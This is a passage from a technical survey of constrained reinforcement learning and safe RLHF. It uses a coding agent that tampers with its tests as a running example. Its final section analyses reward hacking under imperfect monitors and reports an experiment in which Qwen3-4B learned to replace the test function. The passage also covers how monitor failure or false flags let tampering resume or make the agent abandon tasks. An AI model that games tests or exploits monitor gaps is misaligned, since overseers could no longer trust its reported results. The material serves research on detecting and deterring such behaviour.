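Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to set κ. The designer can increase κ by a constant factor at each gradient step until it reaches a maximum, or rescale the estimates in step 1 to a standard deviation of about 1 and keep κ fixed. Rescaling gives κ a similar meaning on different tasks, and they report stable results over a wide range of values. Rescaling does not remove the sampling noise in the measured excess.

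### Benchmark results

Most comparisons of these methods predate 2025 and use simulated robots with small neural networks. In the oldest one covered here, from 2018, Tessler and colleagues compared multiplier ascent with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100 on six robots, each with a torque limit of 25%. Multiplier ascent brought torque below the limit on three robots and to between 25.2% and 26.7% on the others. On the cheetah-like robot, it achieved a reward of 1,547.1 at 26.7% torque. The fixed weight of 0.00001 produced a reward of 2,462.3 but at 40.8% torque, while the two larger weights produced negative rewards.

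Adapting the weight did badly on a two-legged walker. Without any penalty, the robot already met the limit, at 24.6%, and earned a reward of 3,364.1. With multiplier ascent, it earned only 591.6. The grid of fixed weights was also very coarse, with nothing between 0.00001 and 0.1, so the experiment can't rule out that a weight in that range would have matched the adaptive method.

Zhang and colleagues tested P3O in 2022 on two tasks, with five runs each. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay within a narrower area. In PointGather, a robot collects apples and avoids bombs. They compared P3O with three other algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian combines PPO with multiplier ascent, CPO solves an approximate constrained problem at each update, and FOCOPS calculates the best nearby policy and then fits the network to it.

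| Algorithm | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |

P3O earned about a third more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on both tasks. On AntCircle, this is probably because PPO-Lagrangian used little more than half of the allowed cost. P3O came much closer to the limit, as expected with a hinge penalty. Its average cost on PointGather was slightly over the limit, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

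Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a budget of zero in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot had to reach a goal without touching any obstacle, and a collision ended the episode. They trained it with TRPO, an older relative of PPO, with and without their estimated penalty. They also trained it with two constrained methods, CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, each with a cost limit of 0. Over ten runs, the constrained methods still collided relatively often, at a rate similar to that of plain TRPO with a penalty of 1. The estimated penalty greatly reduced collisions, but the robot earned less reward. This suggests that an algorithm given an explicit constraint may still fail to enforce it.

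The newest comparison (Belouadah et al., 2026) covers nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Five tasks limit a robot's speed and four require it to navigate around hazards. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps, with five runs and a cost limit of 25. The table shows six of the tasks, with rewards followed by costs in brackets. CPPO-PID is PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier.

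| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (speed) | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) |
| HalfCheetah (speed) | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |
| Hopper (speed) | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 23.79 (23.7) | 21.78 (22.0) | 6.36 (25.1) |
| PointButton (navigation) | 10.15 (24.4) | 9.05 (24.1) | 1.39 (24.0) |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 27.11 (24.0) | 27.70 (26.8) | 6.23 (24.6) |

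PID control earned more reward than plain multiplier ascent on all three speed tasks, but less than a third as much on the three navigation tasks. The designer also has to choose the controller's gains, and gains that work well on one kind of task may work badly on another. On Hopper, P3O with κ = 20 earned a reward of 1,255 at a constraint cost of 24.4. That reward was twice PPO-Lagrangian's but lower than CPPO-PID's.

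CSPO had the highest reward within the limit on all four navigation tasks. Belouadah and colleagues claim that it also had the best returns on the speed tasks, but their HalfCheetah results contradict this. On that task, FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 and CPPO-PID 2,798, both within the limit, while CSPO had 2,008. They also chose CSPO's correction strength separately for the two kinds of task (0.85 for speed and 0.3 for navigation), but kept the other algorithms' main penalty and multiplier settings the same for both. This may have given CSPO a small advantage.

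### Should the weight be fixed at all?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed weights are usually the wrong choice in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. One of their reasons is that the right weight may not exist. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. A larger x lowers the cosine and raises the sine, so the best allowed point is x = arcsin ε. With a fixed weight c, the objective becomes

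cos x + c sin x

This curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the constraint. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which leaves the whole allowance unused. Setting c to the Lagrange multiplier doesn't help, because the constrained optimum is then the highest point on the curve. With ε = 0.5, for example, the multiplier is about 0.58 and the constrained optimum is x ≈ 0.52. Plain multiplier ascent also fails to converge here, but it finds the optimum at every tested value of ε when proportional-integral control damps the updates strongly enough.

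An agent that can act at random avoids part of this problem. If it chose x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half, its average sine would be 0.5, and its average cosine would also be 0.5, well below the 0.87 at the constrained optimum. The same kind of mixing closes the duality gap in reinforcement learning. But a fixed weight still can't select the right mixture, for the same reason it couldn't select 10% tampering.

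Ramirez and colleagues next argue that finding a suitable weight can take several training runs. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its connections. They began with weights of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active, and then repeatedly tried the geometric mean of the two closest weights whose results lay on either side of the target. The seventh full training run, with a weight of 0.221, came within one percentage point of the target, at 50.5%. A method that adjusts the weight during training can reach the target in one run.

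The paper adds that overshooting the target hurts performance, but its table doesn't show this. Training accuracy was 99.97% with either 25.3% or 84.5% of the connections. Overshooting may hurt performance more on harder tasks.

In another experiment, a simple classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, first as fixed weights and then as dual step sizes. No fixed weight gave exactly 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. Of the 20 step sizes, 15 reached 70%, with an accuracy of 84%. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, and the multiplier did settle at 1.83. They argue that a wrong weight changes the problem that training solves, while a wrong step size only affects how well it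 solves the intended one. Adjusting the multiplier added about 5% to the computing time here and under 2% in the digit experiment.

The last argument is that constraints make developers easier to hold accountable. A constraint sets a level that others can check, such as a fairness gap of zero, and relaxing it is a visible change to the specification. With a fixed weight, a developer can relax the same requirement by lowering a number in a configuration file, which looks like routine tuning. Others can still measure the gap, but they have no stated level to compare it with.

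Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities without a clear threshold, and that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. They also acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that damping the oscillations adds settings to tune. They add that a model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data, although this is equally true of models trained with penalties.

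They also exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the violation and which they describe as principled, so their criticism doesn't cover hinge penalties like P3O's. A hinge works even in the cosine example, where with ε = 0.5 any weight above about 1.73 puts the lowest point at x ≈ 0.52. This threshold is three times the Lagrange multiplier because, in a problem with a duality gap, the weight must also be large enough to rule out distant points such as π/2.

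Some researchers favour fixed weights for practical reasons. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplier methods depend heavily on λ's starting value and step size, and that poor choices can be catastrophic for both reward and cost. P3O adds only one setting, κ. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that a penalty in the reward works with any algorithm that estimates values, and needs neither a separate cost function nor a cost threshold. But the designer still has to identify the unsafe states.

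Which side is right depends largely on the budget. For an average budget above zero, the objections to a fixed linear weight are strong, and a hinge or a damped multiplier is a better choice. With a budget of zero, the weight doesn't have to fall within a narrow range, and the remaining risk is a weight so large that the agent fails to learn. The accountability argument applies in both cases, but a developer can answer it by publishing the required level and testing the agent against it, however the agent was trained.

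### Making the multiplier part of the state

Damping makes training settle on one policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead let the multiplier keep changing after training, and they give the agent its current value as an input. The method has two phases:

1. During training, draw many combinations of a state and a value of λ. Use any reinforcement learning algorithm to train one policy π(s, λ) that maximises r − λ(c − d) for whichever λ it receives.
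2. During deployment, start with λ = 0. Run the policy for a fixed number of steps, measure the cost, update λ as in multiplier ascent, and continue with the new value.

In the monitoring task, the multipliers act as bonuses for time spent at the two sites. If the agent spends too little time at one site, the bonus there rises until the agent goes back. This keeps the agent moving between places and dividing its time in the right proportions.

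The paper proves that, in the long run, the agent's actual behaviour satisfies every constraint with probability 1. Its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the constrained optimum, where B is the largest possible difference between a single step's cost and the budget. For the coding agent B is 0.9, so its average reward is within 0.324 of the optimum with η = 0.8 and within about 0.004 with η = 0.01. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, which excludes a budget of zero.

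The guarantee holds over the whole sequence of actions, but not necessarily over any shorter stretch. If the coding agent updates λ after every 20 tasks with η = 0.8, it eventually repeats a cycle of tampering with 20 tasks in a row and then working honestly on the next 180. This satisfies an average budget of 10%, but not the same limit on each batch of 20 tasks.

The method also depends on a monitor that keeps working after deployment. If the monitor fails and reports no tampering, the measured cost is always below the budget, so λ falls by 0.08 after every 20 tasks. Within nine updates λ drops below 0.6, and from then on the agent tampers on every task.

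## Constraints in language-model training

When a language model answers a single prompt, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so training has the same one-choice structure as the coding example. Unlike in that example, developers usually have to learn the reward and the cost from human judgements, and they add a term that penalises moving away from an earlier version of the model. This term changes which constraint penalties are exact.

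### From human preferences to a limit on harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that differences in score predict these choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, annotators prefer response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

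so a response that scores 1 point higher wins about 73% of comparisons. The language model then trains to earn high scores, minus a KL penalty. The KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's responses y. It is zero when the trained model π behaves exactly like the reference model π_ref, and a weight β sets how much each unit costs.

A single score mixes helpfulness with harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. The researchers therefore had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each response safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave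 one overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which should give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the resulting problem in one formula, which in the notation used here is

maximise J_r(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

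Dai and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. Many of the same researchers had trained a language model with a cost model and an adaptive multiplier a few months earlier, in *BeaverTails* (2023), but later work builds on *Safe RLHF*.

Dai and colleagues began with the rule that every response must have a cost of at most zero. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Harmless responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. Suppose each harmless response has a cost of −4 and each harmful one a cost of +6. A limit of 0 then allows up to 40% of responses to be harmful, and a limit of −3 allows up to 10%. If the model learned to write harmless responses with a cost of −9, the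 limit of −3 would again allow up to 40%.

### How the KL penalty changes exactness

With a KL penalty, the best policy for a fixed linear penalty λ has a known formula, which appears both in Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, and in Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*:

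π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its penalised reward.

Suppose the reference version of the coding agent tampers on 1% of tasks. We can treat honest work and tampering as two possible responses with average rewards of 0.4 and 1. The agent then maximises

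0.4 + (0.6 − λ)x − β [ x ln(x/0.01) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/0.99) ]

Setting the slope to zero gives the odds of tampering:

x/(1 − x) = (0.01/0.99) × exp((0.6 − λ)/β)

| Linear penalty (λ) | Best share of tampering with β = 0.1 | Best share without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.36 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1% | any |
| 0.83 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0185% | 0 |
| 2 | about 8 in a billion | 0 |

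At λ = 1, the odds of tampering are about 1.85 in 10,000. This λ would have eliminated tampering without the KL penalty, but with the penalty no finite λ does, because the odds fall exponentially as λ rises and never reach zero. Each tenfold reduction in the odds requires raising λ by another 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23. As with the entropy bonus discussed earlier, the cause is an infinite slope at x = 0. An agent that met the zero-tolerance constraint by never tampering would incur a KL penalty of only 0.001.

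A developer who needs the tampering rate to be exactly zero has to make tampering impossible, for instance by making the test files read-only. In practice, a rate of 8 in a billion may be low enough.

The KL penalty makes average budgets easier to meet. Without it, a fixed linear penalty could not select a tampering rate of 10%, because all rates tied at λ = 0.6. With it, every λ has exactly one best policy. A λ of 0.36 gives a tampering rate of 10%, and a λ of about 0.83 gives 0.1%. A hinge penalty is still exact for budgets above zero, as long as its weight is larger than the λ that meets the budget.

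The right λ depends on the gain from tampering, the reference model's tampering rate and β. With the earlier mix of hard and easy tasks (gains of 0.9 and 0.3), the average gain is still 0.6, but at λ = 1 the agent tampers on 0.37% of hard tasks and almost no easy ones. The overall rate is about 0.19%, ten times the rate when every task has a gain of 0.6. A smaller β also increases the effect of errors in λ. If λ is too low by 0.05, the odds of tampering rise by a factor of 1.6 with β = 0.1 and by a factor of 148 with β = 0.01.

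The optimum also depends on the reference model. Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds, each using the previous round's model as its reference. If the reward, λ and β stay the same, three rounds have the same optimum as one round with a third of the KL weight. At λ = 1, the coding agent's odds of tampering fall to about 6 in 100 million after three rounds. At λ = 0.5, which is less than the gain from tampering, the odds rise each round, and the agent tampers on 17% of tasks after the third.

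Dierking and colleagues generalise the odds formula. If every response expressing one viewpoint earns at least Δ more reward than every response expressing the opposite one, training multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward viewpoint by at least exp(Δ/β). (They use β for the inverse of the KL weight, so they write exp(βΔ).) In the coding example with λ = 1, honest work has a penalised advantage of 0.4, so the odds in its favour rise by a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55.

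A constraint can also govern how often a model expresses each viewpoint, by requiring the mix to stay within a tolerance ε of a target. If ε is above zero and the constraint rules out the unconstrained optimum, some finite penalty weight gives the same solution as the constraint. Matching the target exactly (ε = 0) would generally require an infinite weight. Positive and zero budgets differ in the same way in the coding example.

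These formulas describe the optimal policy, which training may not reach. In one experiment, Dierking and colleagues used RLHF to train Llama-3.1 towards one side of various cultural values. The model chose the trained side on 52% of new questions with a KL weight of 0.2, and on 86% to 96% with weights of 0.02 or less. At the smallest weight, 0.001, the formula predicts almost 100% for typical reward gaps, but the model chose the trained side on only 92%. Training may therefore leave far more of an unwanted behaviour than the formula predicts.

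### Fixed and adaptive weights in *Safe RLHF*

Dai and colleagues find λ with a form of multiplier ascent. They keep a moving average of the cost and, after each policy update, change the logarithm of λ in proportion to λ times the average's excess over the cost limit. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive.

Their implementation also ties the KL penalty to λ. It adds half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then divides the objective by 1 + λ. Multiplying by 1 + λ gives the effective objective, r − λc with a KL weight of (1 + λ)β/2. This weight equals β when λ = 1 and grows with λ, so even an infinite λ could reduce the coding agent's odds of tampering only by a factor of exp(2/β). With β = 0.1, the value they used, the lowest possible probability of tampering is about 2 in 100 billion, which is negligible. With β = 1, it is about 0.14%.

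To test whether adapting λ, the weight on the harmfulness penalty, helps, "Safe RLHF" also trained models with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. The models with weights of 1 and 2 improved on both, but by less than the model trained with an adaptive λ.

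The last result is surprising in light of the formula above. If the adaptive method settles at some λ, a model trained with that λ from the start has the same optimum, as long as the KL weight matches. The best fixed weight may have been one that Dai and colleagues did not test, perhaps between 1 and 2. A changing λ may also lead to a better model in a limited number of training steps. The comparison supports adaptive weights as a way to avoid a search, but it doesn't rule out a fixed weight that does as well. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of developers adjusting the weights on helpfulness and safety by hand instead.

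After three rounds of training, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts, and human ratings of helpfulness improved. The constraint was only one of several possible causes, because each round also used newly labelled data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

Several later methods keep this formulation and change one part. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same update for λ to models that also take images as input. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy the constraint, and aims for a guarantee that holds with high probability.

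### A fixed hinge penalty: CS-RLHF

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the multiplier with a hinge penalty on the average cost. Its method, CS-RLHF, gives this penalty a fixed weight κ, set to 20 in the main experiments, and adds a KL penalty. The average cost of each batch of responses determines whether the hinge applies.

Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the objective without the KL penalty. According to the theorem, if every reward lies between −R_max and R_max and κ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum. The threshold for κ is too small by a factor of two, because the proof assumes that the constrained optimum has a non-negative expected reward, which does not follow from the bounds on the rewards.

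Suppose a safe response earns −1 and a harmful one earns +1, with costs of 0 and 1 and a limit of 0. For ε = 0.6, the theorem requires κ ≥ 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. But a harmful response gains 2, which is more than this penalty, so the best policy is always harmful and exceeds the limit by 1 instead of 0.6. The correct condition follows from comparing the two policies. The best penalised policy π̂ does at least as well as the constrained optimum π*, which incurs no penalty, so

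κ × excess ≤ J_r(π̂) − J_r(π*) ≤ 2R_max

The excess is therefore at most ε if κ ≥ 2R_max/ε. The same condition on κ is enough with a KL penalty if the reference model meets the limit. The original constant is correct if rewards are never negative.

Even the corrected theorem allows an excess of up to ε, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that the method works by "guaranteeing feasibility". With κ = 20 and rewards between −10 and 10, the bound on the excess is 1. Every policy satisfies that bound, because the cost in CS-RLHF is a probability between 0 and 1. The exact-penalty theorem for the hinge guarantees no excess, but only if κ is above the Lagrange multiplier, which the developer would have to estimate.

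#### What the guarantee covers

As Pandit and colleagues state, the guarantee limits the average cost over prompts and responses, not the cost of any single response. If one training prompt in twenty asks for help with a crime, a model that always complies but is otherwise harmless has an average cost of about 0.05, which satisfies any limit of 0.05 or more. If harmful requests are more common after deployment than in training, the average cost will also be higher.

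The limit in their experiments is unclear. Their list of settings gives d as −0.4 and −0.5. Taken literally, these values would turn the hinge into an ordinary linear penalty that always applies, because a probability can't be negative. The minus sign more likely follows the convention in *Safe RLHF*, in which case the limits are 0.4 and 0.5. An average limit that high would allow almost half of all responses to be harmful. The printed training loss also has a sign error that would reward cost, although the gradient formula in the main text is correct.

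The small batches may have made training stricter than such a limit suggests. The settings list four prompts per processor. If the hinge uses the average of four responses and the limit is 0.4, two harmful responses are enough to trigger the penalty. A model that is harmful 10% of the time would then trigger it in about one batch in twenty, although its true average is well below the limit.

#### The cost model

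The guarantee also depends on the cost model, because the limit applies to measured cost. If training finds harmful responses that this model scores as safe, they are not penalised. Pandit and colleagues trained a new cost model on 2,500 prompts and responses that people labelled safe or unsafe, without any rankings. They argue that rankings can overwhelm the safety labels, because k responses have only k labels but k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare. In their example with five responses, a response labelled safe gets a positive score only because another safe response is more harmless.

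This argument does not fit the loss function that Dai and colleagues print. That loss has two label terms for every comparison, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. With it, if the safer response in the example scores −0.9, the other settles at −0.45, which still counts as safe.

The measured results favour the new cost model. Pandit and colleagues trained it on the *Safe RLHF* training data and tested both models on 1,000 examples from the test set. The older model flagged 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe, compared with 22 for the new one. The new model missed 8 of 534 unsafe responses, while the older one missed none. These figures imply an accuracy of 57.8% for the older model, but Dai and colleagues reported between 84.5% and 95.6% for theirs. A different model version or a different cut-off between safe and unsafe may explain the gap.

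The two groups also disagree about whether rankings help. When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined cost model. Pandit and colleagues had better results with a classifier. The groups used different training data and different base models, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

#### Results

Pandit and colleagues trained four models to separate the effect of the hinge from that of the cost model. They tested each on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Both people and WildGuard, a safety classifier not used in training, judged the responses.

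| Cost model | Training objective | Safe (people) | Safe and helpful (people) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | fixed hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The hinge improved safety by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 with the new one. Both people and WildGuard found this pattern, so the result probably does not depend on who judged the responses. However, the hinge had a large fixed weight, whereas the multiplier could fall whenever the measured cost was low. The hinge may have done better because its penalty was stronger, and a multiplier with a tighter limit might have matched it.

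When people compared the full CS-RLHF model with *Safe RLHF* on 1,172 prompts, they preferred CS-RLHF on 59.5% for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. The helpfulness figure is lower than the "approximately 60%" that the abstract gives for both.

Pandit and colleagues also varied the weight. When they tuned it between 3 and 10, their cost model still rated about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, it rated all responses safe, but many became much less helpful. In theory, raising the weight of a hinge beyond its threshold should not reduce helpfulness. Noise in small batches may explain the drop, or the limit may have been negative after all, which would keep the penalty on for every batch.

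CS-RLHF can also limit the cost of individual responses after training. The model writes ten drafts for a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest value of r − κ max(0, c − d). If at least one draft is within the limit, κ again has to be 2R_max/ε to guarantee that the chosen draft's measured cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for *Safe RLHF*. Choosing among finished drafts doesn't strictly require a penalty, though, because the system could discard every draft above the limit and return the best of the rest, or refuse if none remain.

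### Does the final model meet the limit?

Multiplier ascent controls only the average over training, but developers usually deploy the final model. Li and colleagues therefore looked for a method whose final model converges.

The KL penalty already helps to prevent oscillation. In the earlier example with a budget of 10% and a step size of 0.8, the coding agent kept switching between tampering on every task and on none. With β = 0.1, a reference rate of 1% and the same step size, it tampers on 80% of tasks at first, then on 1.5%, 2.8%, 4.9%, 7.2%, 8.9% and 9.6%. The rate settles at 10% because a small change in λ now causes only a small change in behaviour.

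This calculation assumes that training finds the best policy before each change in λ. In *Safe RLHF*, the policy and the multiplier both move in small steps, and each reacts to a value of the other that is about to change. Li and colleagues reduce this problem with an "optimistic" method, which has four steps in each round:

1. Predict the next policy, using the previous prediction of λ.
2. Predict the next λ, using the previous predicted policy.
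3. Update the actual policy, using the predicted λ.
4. Update the actual λ, using the predicted policy.

The paper proves an upper bound on the distance between the current policy and multiplier and their optimal values, and this bound shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the reference model gives every response some minimum probability, and that some policy meets every constraint by a margin. The last assumption rules out a limit of zero on a non-negative cost, because no policy can get below that limit. The proof also assumes that training can assign any probabilities to the responses. For neural networks, the paper proves only that the final model comes close to the optimum, and how close depends on the errors in each update.

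The paper illustrates the method with two responses. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, but the first may have a probability of at most 0.3. The reference model already gives it that probability, so the best policy is the reference model. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both updates, the optimistic method converges and the ordinary one does not. A linear approximation near the optimum suggests that the ordinary method would also converge if both step sizes were below about 0.24, because the KL penalty slightly damps the oscillation.

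Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. The optimistic version ended up within the safety limit, and the ordinary version was less safe. They deliberately chose step sizes that make the ordinary method unstable, using about five times the policy learning rate in *Safe RLHF* and more than ten times the multiplier step size. The experiment therefore shows that the optimistic method tolerates poor settings, but not that it is better when both methods are well tuned. The reward and cost models that guided training also scored the final responses, so human judges might find a smaller improvement.

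The version in this experiment is simpler than the one in the proof. It trains the policy in the usual way and changes only the update for λ, replacing the current excess g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1). Over many rounds, these updates add up so that the logarithm of λ depends on the accumulated excess plus the current excess. This is proportional-integral control, the same damping that helps with simulated robots, applied to the logarithm of λ.

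## Reward hacking when violations are only partly detected

In the coding example, the monitor has so far caught every case of tampering and never flagged honest work. Real monitors miss some tampering and flag some honest work. Missed violations raise the penalty a designer needs, while false flags limit how large the penalty can usefully be. On hard tasks this limit can be lower than the penalty needed, and then no penalty makes honest work the agent's best choice.

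### How large a penalty on flags must be

Suppose honest work passes the tests with probability p, and tampering always passes. The monitor flags a tampered output with probability q, the detection rate, and an honest output with probability f, the false-flag rate. Each flag subtracts w, the flag penalty, from the reward. The expected rewards are then

honest work: p − fw

tampering: 1 − qw

Honest work is better if (q − f)w > 1 − p. When q is larger than f, this means

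w > (1 − p)/(q − f)

With p = 0.4, q = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the penalty must exceed 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for a perfect monitor. If q is no greater than f, no penalty can deter tampering, because it lowers an honest agent's expected reward at least as much as a tampering agent's.

An agent that tampers on a share x of its tasks has an expected reward of

p − fw + [1 − p − (q − f)w]x

A flag penalty is therefore the same as a linear penalty of (q − f)w per tampered task plus a fixed penalty of fw on every task. At w = 0.8, (q − f)w is 0.6, which is the Lagrange multiplier λ* from the problem with perfect monitoring.

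If the monitor raises no false flags, deterrence depends only on the product qw. A monitor that catches 8% of tampering deters as much with a penalty of 10 as one that catches 80% with a penalty of 1. The idea comes from the economics of crime, where Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) analysed deterrence in terms of the size of a sanction and the probability that the offender incurs it. The two multiply for an offender who cares only about the average outcome, as a reward-maximising agent does.

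### Why false flags limit the penalty

By Becker's logic, a designer with a weak monitor can compensate with a large penalty. False flags limit how large the penalty can be, because the agent can also give up. Suppose it can return an empty answer, which earns 0 and is never flagged. Honest work is better than giving up only if p − fw is positive, so the penalty w must stay below p/f, which is 8 in the example. With a penalty of 10, honest work earns 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on average, so the agent does best by not attempting any task.

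| Honest pass rate (p) | Penalty needed to deter tampering | Penalty at which giving up becomes better | Penalties that make honest work best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 14 | 0.4 to 14 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 to 8 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 to 2 |
| 6.25% | 1.25 | 1.25 | none |
| 5% | 1.27 | 1 | none |

The range shrinks to nothing at p = f/q, which is 0.0625 here. Honest work produces p/f passes per flag, and tampering produces 1/q. Below that pass rate, tampering produces more passes per flag, so any penalty large enough to stop it also makes honest work worse than doing nothing. At a pass rate of 5%, the agent tampers if the penalty is below 1.25 and does nothing if it is above. A single penalty for a mix of tasks has to work for all of them, which narrows the range further.

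An unnecessarily large penalty did no harm in theory when the monitor was perfect, but with this imperfect monitor an honest agent incurs the penalty on 5% of its tasks.

The upper limit depends on how the monitor treats agents that give up. If it flags empty answers with probability g, the limit becomes p/(f − g), and there is no limit if g ≥ f. A designer could therefore remove the incentive to give up by flagging empty answers as well.

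A constraint on measured violations has the same problem. If the designer allows flags on at most 5% of tasks, the best policy is to work honestly on every task. The best achievable reward rises by 8 per unit of budget below 5% and by 0.8 per unit above it, so every number from 0.8 to 8 is a valid Lagrange multiplier. These are the penalties in the second row of the table. If the designer allows no flags, the agent can satisfy the constraint only by giving up on every task. Under multiplier ascent with a step size of 0.8, this happens gradually. Once the agent is honest, its false flags raise λ by 0.04 per update, and after about 170 updates λ passes 8 and the agent stops attempting tasks.

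### An experiment with a coding model

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalised Qwen3-4B, a small open language model from Alibaba, for a hack it had discovered by itself. The model's task was to solve medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 points for usable code. The environment ran the tests by calling a function, which an answer could replace by defining its own version.

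A first round of the experiment, in December 2025, used three training runs per setting. An answer counted as a hack if the code passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Without intervention, the model found the loophole in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained models hacked 79% of the test problems. In another 14%, the code was correct but also replaced the tests.

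The intervention subtracted 3 points, the full reward for passing, from every answer that a monitor flagged. The experiment also tried screening, which drops flagged answers so that they have no effect on training. There were four kinds of monitor:

- a ground-truth monitor, which ran the real tests and made no mistakes;
- degraded versions of it, with random errors that lowered its accuracy to 90% or 70%;
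- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations;
- a judge, which was another language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that read the answer.

With the ground-truth monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and screening to 0.9%. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, for reasons that remain unclear. The 0.9% under screening probably came from the definition of a hack, which excluded correct answers that replaced the tests. The monitor did not flag these answers, so training still rewarded replacing the tests, and this behaviour became more common.

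With the 90% monitor, one of the three penalty runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. Hacking exceeded 20% in no other penalty run, whichever monitor was used. The probe was 80% accurate during training, yet none of its penalty runs learned to hack. The judge's accuracy was about 50%, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks, and penalties based on it still gave some protection. Screening was less reliable with the same monitors, as one of three runs with the probe and two of three with the judge learned to hack.

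Less accurate monitors also led to worse coding performance, under both penalties and screening, and performance dropped substantially with the judge. At equal monitor accuracy, the share of problems solved was about 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties. A false flag under screening only wastes an answer, whereas under a penalty it trains the model to avoid legitimate code.

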